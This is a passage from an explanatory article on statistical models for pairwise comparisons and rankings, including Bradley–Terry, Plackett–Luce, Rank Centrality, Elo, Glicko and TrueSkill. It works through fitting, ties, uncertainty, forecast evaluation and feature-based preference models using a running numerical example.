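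P(i | S) = P(i | T) / (the sum of P(k | T) over all k in S).

Under Luce's choice axiom, the relative chances of choosing two items don't depend on what else is available. If 50% of people choose coffee, 25% tea and 25% milk, then two thirds should choose coffee when the milk runs out. Luce proved that choices obey the axiom exactly when each item has a strength and people choose each item with probability proportional to its strength. For two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

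The standard objection to the axiom is that it handles near-copies badly. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. Under the axiom, the share of drivers falls to a third, although nobody has a reason to stop driving. Yellott showed that a milder assumption is enough to single out Gumbel errors among models with independent errors that all follow one distribution. The assumption is that if we offer k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk, the chance of someone choosing coffee does not depend on k.

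As *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out, the axiom places no restriction on pairwise data, because a pair contains no smaller set to choose from. The corresponding condition for pairs is the product rule,

p(i, j) × p(j, k) × p(k, i) = p(i, k) × p(k, j) × p(j, i),

which is equivalent to saying that odds multiply. In the running example, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C. The odds for A over C should then be 13.5 to 1, a win probability of 93%, but A won only 60 of 100 comparisons with C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three results, so any fit is a compromise.

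The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings. It assumes that the evaluator chooses the best item with probabilities proportional to strength, then chooses the best of the remaining items in the same way, and so on. If X, Y and Z have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the ranking X, Y, Z has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the ranking Z, Y, X has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. Adding independent Gumbel errors to the scores and sorting the results gives the same probabilities. For any two items, the probability that one ranks above the other is the Bradley–Terry win probability, which is 3/5 for X over Y.

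Analysts with ranking data can fit this model directly, or break each ranking into pairs and use the Bradley–Terry model. The pairs are not independent, since someone who ranks X above Y and Y above Z must also rank X above Z. Fang and colleagues note that analysts can still estimate scores as if the pairs were independent, but the usual margins of error no longer apply.

### What a gap of one unit means

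Since only differences between scores matter, analysts can set one item's score to zero or make the scores average zero. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) uses the second convention, so an item's strength equals its odds of beating an average item.

In the Bradley–Terry model, each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

| Gap in scores | Win probability of the better item |
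|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

One unit is about 174 points on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. In Thurstone's Case V, a one-unit gap means a win probability of 76%, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

The size of the unit depends on how noisy the judgements are. If two panels judge the same essays and the second panel's errors are half as large, its scores will be twice as far apart. Comparing score gaps from separate studies is therefore risky. A gap measures how reliably people prefer one item to another, which is not quite the same as how much better the preferred item is. For example, a trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that most people miss.

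### Fitting the scores

The usual way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of p(i, j)^c(i, j) over all ordered pairs of items, where c(i, j) is the number of times evaluators preferred i to j. Taking logarithms and collecting terms gives

log-likelihood = Σ w(i) × s(i) − Σ m(i, j) × log(exp(s(i)) + exp(s(j))).

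The first sum runs over items and the second over pairs, w(i) is item i's total wins, and m(i, j) is the number of times evaluators compared i with j. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for every item i

w(i) = Σ m(i, j) × p(i, j),

where the sum runs over i's opponents. The right-hand side is the number of wins that item i should expect, given the scores. The best scores are therefore those that make every item's expected wins equal to its actual wins.

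In the running example, with C's score set to 0, the inferred scores are about 1.03 for A and 1.17 for B.

| Result | Observed wins | Fitted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 46.4 |
| A over C | 60 | 73.6 |
| B over C | 90 | 76.4 |

The fitted model matches each item's total number of wins. For example, A's fitted wins are 46.4 + 73.6 = 120. But its predictions for individual pairs are well off. It gives A only a 46% chance of beating B, even though A won 60 of their 100 comparisons. This is the best fit available with one score per item, but it doesn't describe the data well.

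The fit can miss A's victory over B because the part of the likelihood that depends on the scores uses only the win totals and the number of comparisons of each pair. Suppose A had lost to B 46–54 and beaten C 74–26, while B had beaten C 76–24. The totals would still be 120, 130 and 50, so the scores would be the same. As Hamilton and colleagues recount, Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that only the Bradley–Terry model has this property. Their argument uses the same kind of change, reversing one win for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, which leaves every total the same. If the totals hold all the information about the scores, this reversal cannot change how the likelihood depends on the scores, and that forces the win probabilities to obey the product rule.

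If evaluators compare every pair equally often, the scores rank the items in the same order as their win totals. Suppose item i has a higher score than item k. Then i has a higher chance than k of beating each of the other items, and a better than even chance of beating k. Since every pair is compared equally often, i has more expected wins than k. In the fitted model, each item's expected wins equal its actual wins, so i has more actual wins too. By the same reasoning, items with equal scores have equal win totals. The model therefore gives the same order as the Borda count, and fitting it adds only the distances between scores.

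Ranking by wins and ranking by fitted strength can give different orders when items have unequal numbers of comparisons. Suppose X beats Y in 60 of 100 comparisons, Y beats Z in 600 of 900, and nobody compares X with Z. Y has more wins than X and a higher win rate, 64% against 60%. But the fitted strengths are 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z, which puts X first. The model accounts for X having faced only Y, while Y mostly faced the weaker Z. It also gives X a 75% chance of beating Z, even though the two were never compared.

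### When the scores are infinite

An item that wins all its comparisons has no finite maximum likelihood score, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. The same thing can happen to groups. If members of one chess club win every game against members of another, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap between the clubs is infinite, even if results within each club are mixed.

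L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a unique, finite solution exists if and only if, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. This is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, which needs only a chain of comparisons, regardless of who won. The running example meets this condition, since every item has beaten every other at least ten times.

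A common remedy is to add a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing the data. Newman assumes that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item. Every item has then both beaten and lost to the same imaginary item, so Ford's condition always holds.

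Suppose an item has won all three of its comparisons against average opponents. Without the prior, its estimated chance of winning the next one is 100%. The prior brings its record to four wins and one loss, which lowers the estimate to 80%. After 30 wins out of 30, the estimate with the prior would be 97%. In the running example, where each item has 200 real comparisons, the prior lowers A's score only from 1.03 to 1.02 and B's from 1.17 to 1.16.

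Another option is to subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to a normal prior and is a form of regularisation, which pulls estimates away from extreme values. Both approaches pull scores towards the average, especially for items with few comparisons. That stops an item from reaching the top after a few lucky wins, but it also keeps an excellent new item's score near the average until it has been compared more often.

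### Computing the scores

The equation for the best scores has no general closed-form solution. Zermelo's method is to rewrite it as

v(i) = w(i) / Σ (m(i, j) / (v(i) + v(j))),

put guesses for the strengths into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. In the running example, if all strengths start at 1, A's new strength is 120/(50 + 50) = 1.2. Using this value, B's is 130/(45.5 + 50) = 1.36, and C's is then 0.57. After three rounds, the scores of A and B relative to C are 1.01 and 1.16, already close to the final answer.

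*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes this method as one of a broader family called MM algorithms. At each step, the algorithm replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current estimate and never exceeds it elsewhere. Maximizing the simpler function therefore never reduces the likelihood.

Zermelo's method can be slow when there are many items. Its speed depends crucially on how well connected the comparison graph is, according to *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020). For example, if only a few comparisons join two large groups, the method may take many rounds to place one group relative to the other.

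Newman found a much faster version by keeping wins and losses separate:

v(i) = Σ (c(i, j) × v(j) / (v(i) + v(j))) / Σ (c(j, i) / (v(i) + v(j))).

Newman's method reaches the same solution as Zermelo's in fewer rounds. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took an average of 1,270 rounds and Newman's took 12. On real judgements about which of two photographed people looked older, covering 9,097 photographs, Zermelo's method took 911 rounds and Newman's took 22. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends Newman's method to rankings of several items and reports that it needs roughly 5 to 400 times fewer rounds than the older approach.

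Newman's method works if we update one item at a time and use each new value immediately, but Fang and colleagues point out that it may fail if we update all the items together. For example, suppose there are only two items and one beats the other 60–40, so the correct ratio of strengths is 1.5. If both strengths start at 1, updating them in turn gives 1.5 and 1, which is the correct ratio. Updating them together gives 1.5 and 0.67, then 1 and 1 again, and this cycle repeats forever.

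For small problems none of this matters much. The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, which any statistical package can fit.

### Rank Centrality

Rank Centrality, the method of Negahban and colleagues, estimates the same strengths without maximising a likelihood. It uses a random walk on the comparison graph that tends to move from losers to winners, and scores each item by the share of time the walk spends there. The steps are as follows:

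1. For each pair that evaluators have compared, calculate the share of comparisons that each item won.
2. Find the largest number of different opponents that any item has, and call it d.
3. From item i, move to each opponent j with probability 1/d times the share of comparisons that j won against i. Otherwise stay at i.
4. Find the long-run share of time at each item, for instance by applying the moves repeatedly until the shares stop changing.

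In the running example, every item has two opponents, so d = 2. A lost 40% of its comparisons with B, so the walk moves from A to B with probability 0.4/2 = 0.2.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In the long run, the walk spends 3/7 of its time at A, 3/7 at B and 1/7 at C. On the logarithmic scale, A and B both score 1.10 when C is at 0. Maximum likelihood puts B first and Kemeny's rule puts A first, while Rank Centrality ties them. A does better under Rank Centrality than under maximum likelihood because beating a strong item counts for more. The walk is often at B, so A's wins over B bring it many visits, while B's many wins over C matter less because the walk is seldom at C.

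Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood disagree here because the data don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If the data fitted it perfectly, both methods would recover the true strengths. To check this for Rank Centrality, suppose the walk spends time at each item in proportion to its strength. The flow from i to j is then proportional to v(i) × v(j)/(v(i) + v(j)), and so is the flow from j to i. The two flows cancel, so the shares of time don't change.

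This is why the same d applies to every item. If we divided by each item's own number of opponents instead, the flows would balance only when the time at each item was proportional to its strength multiplied by its number of opponents, so items would score higher just for having many opponents. An older random-walk method has this flaw. In Negahban and colleagues' simulations with 400 items, the errors of Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood were almost identical and kept shrinking as the number of comparisons per pair grew, while the errors of the older walks and of simple win shares levelled off.

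The maximum likelihood strengths are also the long-run shares of a walk like Rank Centrality's, in which we divide the rate of moves between i and j by v(i) + v(j). We don't know the strengths in advance, so we start by treating them as equal, find the long-run shares, use those as the new strengths, and repeat. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the first pass is Rank Centrality, and further passes lead to the maximum likelihood solution.

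Rank Centrality is as vulnerable to sparse data as maximum likelihood. When Negahban and colleagues applied it to the 2002 NASCAR season, it ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second among 83 drivers, although each had driven well in just a single race. The researchers suggest adding one imaginary win for each member of every compared pair, which makes the random walk less sensitive to a few results.

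### Ties

Evaluators sometimes want to call two items equal. The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each item, as chess ratings do. This method uses ties to estimate scores but doesn't give the probability that the next comparison will be a tie.

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model from around 1970 provide one. Csiszár (2010), in *EM algorithms for permutation models*, gives the formula of Rao and Kupper,

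P(i beats j) = v(i) / (v(i) + θ × v(j)), with θ greater than 1.

The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting the probabilities of a win for either side from 1. One can interpret log θ as the threshold by which one impression must exceed the other for an evaluator to name a winner. Davidson's model, which Newman uses, instead makes the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie proportional to v(i), v(j) and 2ν√(v(i) × v(j)), where ν controls how common ties are.

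Suppose one third of comparisons between equal items end in ties, so that θ = 2 and ν = 0.5. For an item four times as strong as its opponent, the models give these probabilities:

| | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Davidson | 57% | 29% | 14% |

In Davidson's model, wins still outnumber losses by four to one, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for the comparisons that produce a winner. In Rao and Kupper's model, the ratio rises to six to one. Davidson's model also supports counting a tie as half a win. At its maximum likelihood solution, each item's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal the observed total, so with a balanced set of comparisons, the model ranks items by their wins plus half their ties.

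### How certain are the scores and the ranks?

The more sharply the likelihood peaks, the more precisely the data determine the scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from comparing items i and j is m(i, j) × p(i, j) × (1 − p(i, j)), where m(i, j) is the number of comparisons and p(i, j) is the probability that i beats j. Each comparison provides the most information when the items are evenly matched and little when one almost always wins.

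If we treat the running example's counts as a sample, the standard errors of A's and B's scores relative to C are 0.18 and 0.19. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.67 to 1.39 for A and 0.81 to 1.54 for B. Four times as many comparisons of each pair would halve their width.

To judge whether B is really ahead of A, it is better to look at the gap between their scores than to check whether these intervals overlap. Overlap can mislead because both intervals include uncertainty about C, which serves as the zero point and has no interval of its own. If C did unusually badly by chance, A and B would both look too good, but the gap between them would change much less. B is ahead by 0.15, with a standard error of 0.17, so the interval for the gap runs from −0.19 to 0.48, which includes zero and leaves it unclear which of the two is better.

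Making the scores sum to zero avoids treating one item as perfectly known. Fang and colleagues cite work that recommends this convention because it minimises the variance of the estimates. Researchers still need to test the gaps between scores directly.

All these intervals assume that the model is right and that the comparisons are independent, but real data may well violate both assumptions. For example, one person's answers are often correlated, so 100 comparisons from five people usually contain less information than 100 from 100 people. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models that allow for dependence and finds them more realistic but numerically difficult to fit.

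Uncertainty about ranks is different from uncertainty about scores. In the running example, C is clearly third, although we know its distance from the others only roughly. Either A or B could be first. Conversely, if 20 items have scores within 0.1 of each other and the margin of error on each gap is 0.15, we know every score quite precisely, but any item could be first or last.

We can find an item's range of plausible ranks by counting the items that are clearly better or clearly worse. With n items, its best plausible rank is one plus the number clearly above it, and its worst is n minus the number clearly below it. A gap between two items counts as clear if it exceeds a margin of error. This margin has to be wide enough to cover all the gaps at once, because many separate tests produce false differences. Among 100 equally good items, an ordinary 95% test would wrongly find a difference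 between each item and about five of the other 99. Fang and colleagues report that the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap works well for setting the margin. It simulates the random errors many times, records the largest error among all the gaps each time, and sets the margin at a value that this largest error rarely exceeds.

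## How are future comparisons predicted?

Future comparisons fall into three kinds. The first is between two items that evaluators have already compared, either with each other, as in a chess rematch, or with other items. The second involves a new item, such as an essay that nobody has judged yet. The third is one particular person's choice, which may differ from what most people prefer. A list of latent scores is enough to predict the first kind. It has no score for a new item and gives the same forecast for every evaluator, so predicting the other two kinds requires information about the items or the people.

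### Updating ratings after every game

Scores fitted by maximum likelihood give a forecast for any two known items, but the fit counts a game from ten years ago as much as yesterday's. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959, adjusts the two players' ratings after each game instead. If player i has rating r(i), i's expected score against j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400)).

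This is the Bradley–Terry win probability in chess units. After the game, i's rating becomes

r(i) + K × (y − E),

where y is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction, and K sets the size of the step.

Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, and K is 24. The favourite's expected score is 0.64, so the favourite would gain 24 × 0.36 = 8.6 points with a win and lose 24 × 0.64 = 15.4 points with a loss. If the favourite loses, the ratings become 1584.6 and 1515.4, and the favourite's expected score in a rematch falls to 0.60.

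This rule is a small step towards the maximum likelihood scores. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j. If i wins, the game adds log p to the log-likelihood, and the derivative of log p with respect to i's score is 1 − p. If i loses, the game adds log(1 − p), whose derivative is −p. Both derivatives equal y − p, where y is 1 if i wins and 0 if i loses, and the derivative with respect to j's score has the opposite sign. Moving each score slightly along its derivative therefore gives Elo's update. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives the update this way, as a stochastic gradient step, which uses one observation at a time instead of the whole record. On the scale of latent scores, K = 24 corresponds to a step size of 0.14.

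Elo's update is exactly a gradient step only with the logistic curve. Elo's original version used the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) points out that its update is not a gradient step for Thurstone's model. A true gradient step would include another factor that grows with the gap between the players' ratings, so it would change the ratings more after a big upset.

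A larger K corrects a wrong rating faster but makes the rating fluctuate more. If a player with a wrong rating meets evenly matched opponents whose ratings are correct, K = 24 halves the error in about 20 games on average. But even if the player's strength stays constant, the rating keeps fluctuating around the right value with a standard deviation of about 46 points. Doubling K halves the error in about 10 games but raises the standard deviation to about 66 points.

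Elo is simple, but it has some theoretical support. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) proves that when the Bradley–Terry model is true, Elo learns the scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives a guarantee that doesn't require the model to be true. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the ratings stay within fixed bounds, Elo's average log loss over T games among N players exceeds that of the best fixed ratings, chosen with hindsight, by at most a constant times √(N/T). This bound ensures good forecasts only if some fixed set of ratings would have forecast the games well.

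### Tracking uncertainty and change

Elo treats a newcomer's rating as if it were as reliable as a veteran's. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this the system's fundamental weakness. His own earlier system, Glicko, gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, or RD, which is roughly the standard error of the rating. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, sets out the formulas. For a single game against an opponent with rating r(j) and deviation RD(j), they are

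g = 1 / √(1 + 3q² × RD(j)²/π²), with q = ln(10)/400,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g × (r − r(j))/400)),

new RD² = 1 / (1/RD² + q² × g² × E × (1 − E)),

new r = r + new RD² × q × g × (y − E).

The factor g is always below one and falls as the opponent's RD rises, so a result against an opponent whose rating is uncertain counts for less. The new RD replaces Elo's fixed K. For example, when a player rated 1500 beats an opponent rated 1600 whose RD is 50, the winner's rating rises by about 9 points if the winner's RD is also 50. If the winner's RD is 200, the rating rises by about 112 points and the RD falls to 176.

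Between rating periods, Glicko replaces RD² with RD² + c², up to a maximum RD of 350, because a player's strength may have changed. A player's rating therefore moves quickly again after a long break. Glicko-2 also raises RD after a run of surprising results, which may mean that the player has suddenly improved.

Forecasts should also reflect uncertainty in the ratings. Glickman replaces RD(j) in the formula for g with √(RD(i)² + RD(j)²), which moves the forecast towards 50%. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76% if both ratings are exact, but only 65% if both players have an RD of 350.

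Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, developed a similar system for Microsoft's Xbox games. TrueSkill represents what is known about each player's skill by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Performances in a game vary around these skills as in Thurstone's model, with variance β². Leaving draws aside, the probability that player 1 wins is

Φ((μ(1) − μ(2)) / √(2β² + σ(1)² + σ(2)²)).

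After each game, Bayes' rule gives a new distribution for each player's skill. This distribution is no longer exactly normal, so TrueSkill replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. Before the next game, it adds a little variance because skills may change. TrueSkill models a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, which lets it estimate individual skills from team results.

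The researchers compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test version of Halo 2. In one-on-one games, TrueSkill picked the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. Elo was slightly better in games between small teams. The difference was larger in a second test, in which each system selected the 20% of games it rated as most evenly matched and the other system predicted the winners. In one-on-one games, Elo was wrong on 41% of TrueSkill's selection, while TrueSkill was wrong on 31% of Elo's, so many of the games Elo rated as close were not evenly matched.

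*A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) reports a log loss 0.043 lower than Elo's for international matches between clubs. Leagues are hard to compare because most clubs play mainly within their own country. The Elo baseline started clubs in every league at the same rating, which may explain some of the difference in log loss. Averaging the modified Glicko system's probabilities with those of a quite different model gave the best forecasts overall.

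### Measuring how good a forecast is

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the forecaster favoured the actual winner. It is easy to understand, but it treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one. Log loss takes the probabilities into account. Its expected value is the unavoidable loss from the randomness of the choices plus an extra loss that is zero only if the forecast equals the true probability. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores for the running example show how the two parts compare.

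| Comparison | True win probability | Fitted probability | Lowest possible log loss | Log loss of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.673 | 0.710 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.673 | 0.717 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.325 | 0.387 |
| Average | | | 0.557 | 0.605 |

Predicting 50% for every comparison gives a log loss of 0.693. The fitted scores have a lower loss on average, but only because of their predictions for B against C. For both of A's pairings, predicting 50% would give a lower loss than the fitted scores do.

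A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. This matters to anyone who acts on the probabilities, but a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If the order of the items in each pair is random, always giving the first item a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which item will be chosen. Calibration checks can also miss errors, because analysts usually group similar forecasts together. The fit gives A a 74% chance against C and B a 76% chance against C. An analyst who grouped both as "about 75%" would find that the favourite won exactly 75% of the time, although one forecast is 14 points too high and the other 14 points too low.

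Disagreement among evaluators limits how accurately anyone can predict their choices. If evaluators choose A over B 60% of the time and nothing indicates what the next one will choose, the best possible accuracy is 60%. Averaged over the three pairs in the example, the limit is (60 + 60 + 90)/3 = 70%. The Bradley–Terry fit reaches only 63% because it wrongly predicts B over A.

Repeated judgements help to locate this ceiling, but it can be higher than the rate at which they agree. Two independent answers about a pair with win probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only 52% when p is 0.6. In the example, repeated answers would agree 62% of the time on average, so a forecaster's accuracy of 70% would exceed the agreement rate but would not be suspicious. For a fixed set of pairs, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, or between 62% and 74%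 in the example.

Without such repeats, it is hard to know whether a low score reflects a poor method or erratic choices. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested four rating systems on three collections of human votes between AI models, with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes. They took the votes in order and predicted each one before using it to update the ratings. Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley–Terry predicted between 61% and 70% of the decisive votes correctly, depending on the collection. These three systems had nearly the same accuracy on each collection, which might mean that they were all close to the best that methods using only ratings can achieve. A method that also used the question put to the models could still do better.

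Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Ignoring them when updating the ratings made forecasts more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of rating system and dataset, even though the test still included draws. The average relative gain in accuracy was between 0.5% and 3%, depending on the rating system. Draws were more common on very easy questions, but hardly more common between models with similar ratings. This fits poorly with the usual statistical models of ties, in which evenly matched items tie more often.

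The test data must also match the task. A random split is fine for predicting new comparisons between known items if nothing changes over time. If players improve, the test games should come after the training games, since otherwise the model uses later results to predict earlier games. Glickman rated players on months 1 to 129 of a chess dataset and predicted months 130 to 132. He did not use the results from month 130 to predict month 131, because the contest he was entering required forecasts several months ahead.

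Testing predictions about unseen items requires keeping every comparison that involves those items out of the training data. For a known evaluator, some of that person's answers belong in the training set and others in the test set, while a new evaluator's answers should all be in the test set. Pairs from the same ranking should all go in the same set, because the results of some can be inferred from others.

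### When to use other pairs' results

To predict whether A will beat B, a forecaster can use the share of past comparisons between them that A won. This direct estimate uses no data from other pairs. The Bradley–Terry model pools the results from all pairs, which reduces random error but introduces systematic error if the model is wrong.

In the running example, the fitted probability for A over B is 0.46 and the true one is 0.60, so the squared error is about 0.0186. A direct estimate, the share of wins in m comparisons of A and B, has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4/m = 0.24/m. If we ignore sampling error in the fit, the direct estimate becomes more accurate after about 13 comparisons, or about 5 for B against C, where the results vary less. If the model were off by only two percentage points for A over B, the direct estimate would need about 600 comparisons to be as accurate.

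These numbers are for squared error. Direct estimates from small samples are much riskier under log loss. They give an item with no losses so far a 100% chance of winning, so the log loss is infinite if it then loses.

A weighted average of the direct and fitted estimates can be more accurate than either one. Under the same assumptions, the best weight on the direct estimate for A against B or A against C is m/(m + 13). With m = 100 direct comparisons, this weight is 0.88. The forecast for the 101st comparison of A with C is then about 62%, close to the 60% in the direct comparisons and well below the fitted 74%. In practice, analysts don't know the model's error in advance, so they have to choose the weight by testing it on held-out data.

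Tang, Wang and Jin tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight real datasets, including chess, tennis, online games and votes on AI models, and rejected it on all eight. To compare the two approaches, they then predicted each result from the earlier ones, using either Elo or that pair's past win rate. The table shows four of the datasets, with the average number of comparisons per possible pair.

| Dataset | Items | Comparisons per pair | Log loss, Elo | Log loss, pair's own win rate |
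|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 7,245 players | 0.007 | 0.624 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 15,374 players | 0.013 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 AI models | 181 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 27 card decks | 178 | 0.690 | 0.685 |

In tennis and Scrabble, most pairs have never met, so a pair's own record is nearly useless and pooling results across all pairs, as Elo does, predicts much better. In Hearthstone, a card game in which some decks are strong against particular opponents, the pair's own record predicts better. Both methods improve only slightly on a coin toss there, but the improvement from the pair's own record (0.008) is more than twice that from Elo (0.003).

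The Chatbot Arena votes have about as many comparisons per pair as Hearthstone, yet Elo is still very slightly ahead. One score per language model probably comes so close to the true win probabilities that even 181 comparisons per pair are too few to reveal the difference. The statistical test still rejected the one-score model, because almost 1.5 million votes are enough to detect errors too small to matter for forecasting.

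Tang, Wang and Jin found the same pattern in simulations where they set the true probabilities. Elo predicted best when each player had few games, but more flexible models, including some that allow cycles, did better as games accumulated. They also warn that good forecasts don't guarantee a good ranking. If some pairs meet much more often than others, Elo's ratings can put players in the wrong order even when a consistent order exists and data is unlimited.

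### Items that nobody has compared

To predict how a new item will do, a forecaster has to know something about it. The simplest approach makes the latent score a weighted sum of the item's features. If x(i) is the list of item i's features and θ the list of weights, then

p(i, j) = σ(θ · (x(i) − x(j))),

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose past comparisons of essays suggest that each spelling mistake lowers an essay's score by 0.2. A new essay with three mistakes is then one unit ahead of an otherwise similar essay with eight, which gives it a 73% chance of winning.

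Ordinary logistic regression can fit the weights, using the differences between the two items' features as inputs. It estimates one weight per feature, however many items there are, so it can need far less data than estimating a separate score for each item. Features can also describe the circumstances of a comparison. In Glickman's chess data, playing White was equivalent to about 30 extra rating points, which raises White's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 54%.

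A weighted sum fails if quality depends on the features in a more complicated way. For instance, an essay may improve with length up to a point and then become tedious. Developers of reward models for AI systems replace the sum with a neural network. Another option is a Gaussian process, which Chu and Ghahramani applied to preferences in 2005. It assumes that items with similar features have similar scores, without specifying a formula for the scores.

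A Gaussian process treats the scores of all items, compared or not, as a draw from a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between any two scores according to how similar the items are. The comparisons then update the whole distribution. Suppose every score initially has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we learn that one essay's score is exactly 1. If a new essay's score has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the new essay's expected score becomes 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the correlation is zero, the new essay's score keeps its mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation therefore shows when a new item is too unlike the old ones for a confident forecast. A linear model with a normal prior on its weights is a special case. The main drawback is that the running time of the standard calculations grows with the cube of the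 number of items.

Maystre (2018), in *Efficient Learning from Comparisons*, predicted the results of matches between national football teams, which play only a few matches a year. Their players also play against each other for their clubs, so he represented each team by its players and learned from the much larger number of club matches. His forecasts for international tournaments were more accurate than those of models that used only national team results.

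Features rarely capture everything that evaluators care about. A hybrid model adds a separate correction for each item:

score of i = θ · x(i) + ζ(i).

A penalty on large corrections ζ(i) makes the model rely on features for items with few comparisons. As comparisons accumulate, the correction can account for whatever the features miss. A new item starts with a correction of zero.

*Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) tested these options on several collections of human judgements. The largest contained 110,349 comparisons of 6,072 photographs of faces, in which people had said who looked older. An image-recognition network supplied 75 features for each face. The researchers held out 10% of the comparisons and counted how many each method predicted incorrectly.

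They also used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next pair to compare. Theirs picks the pair whose win probability the data so far determine least precisely. It did as well as or better than random choice and the other methods they tried, though how they modelled the scores often mattered at least as much as how they chose the pairs. The feature-only model improved quickly and then stopped. TrueSkill, which ignores features, improved slowly but steadily. The hybrid model learned as fast as the feature-only model and kept improving.

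To test new items, the researchers began with 3,000 faces and added the other 3,072 after 10,000 comparisons. TrueSkill's error jumped because it had no information about the new faces. The feature-only model's error barely changed, and the hybrid's rose moderately. The new faces were a random sample from the same collection, so this was about the easiest test of predicting unseen items. In a harder test with simulated choices, the researchers trained models to order chest X-rays of younger people by age and then tested them on X-rays of older people. Every method did worse on the older group.

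### One person's choices

The benefit of predicting each person's choices individually depends on how much of the disagreement between people is lasting. If a 60–40 split between A and B comes from people with firm preferences, knowing a person's earlier answer raises the best possible accuracy from 60% to 100%. If each person instead has a 60% chance of choosing A every time, the earlier answer doesn't help, and the best possible accuracy stays at 60%.

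If each person has answered many questions, we can fit separate scores for each person, but usually there are too few answers. Scoring 100 items from one person's answers alone takes at least 99 comparisons to connect all the items, and more to estimate the scores accurately. Collaborative models need fewer answers from each person because they also use answers from people with similar tastes.

Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, analyse a model of this kind. They imagine a table of utilities with a row for each evaluator and a column for each item, and assume that a few hidden factors explain most of it. Evaluator e has a list of tastes u(e), item i has a list of traits v(i), and the utility of i to e is u(e) · v(i), the sum of each taste multiplied by the matching trait. The probability that e chooses i over j is then

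σ(u(e) · (v(i) − v(j))).

Suppose brevity is the only factor, and a short chatbot answer has a value of 1 and a long one −1. Someone whose taste for brevity is 0.8 has a utility gap of 1.6 and picks the short answer 83% of the time. Someone with a taste of −0.8 picks it 17% of the time. A model with one score per answer would predict 50% for both people.

The model infers both tastes and traits from the choices, so the traits, unlike the features in the previous section, don't have to be measured in advance. If people who chose the same songs as Anna also tend to like a song she has never heard, the fitted model will give that song a high utility for her.

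For example, a table of 1,000 evaluators and 100 items has 100,000 entries, but with three factors, about 3,300 numbers determine them all. The researchers prove that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to r(m + n) log(m + n), where r is the number of factors, m the number of evaluators and n the number of items. In the example above, leaving constants aside, that is about 20 comparisons per evaluator. They also prove that no method can do much better in general.

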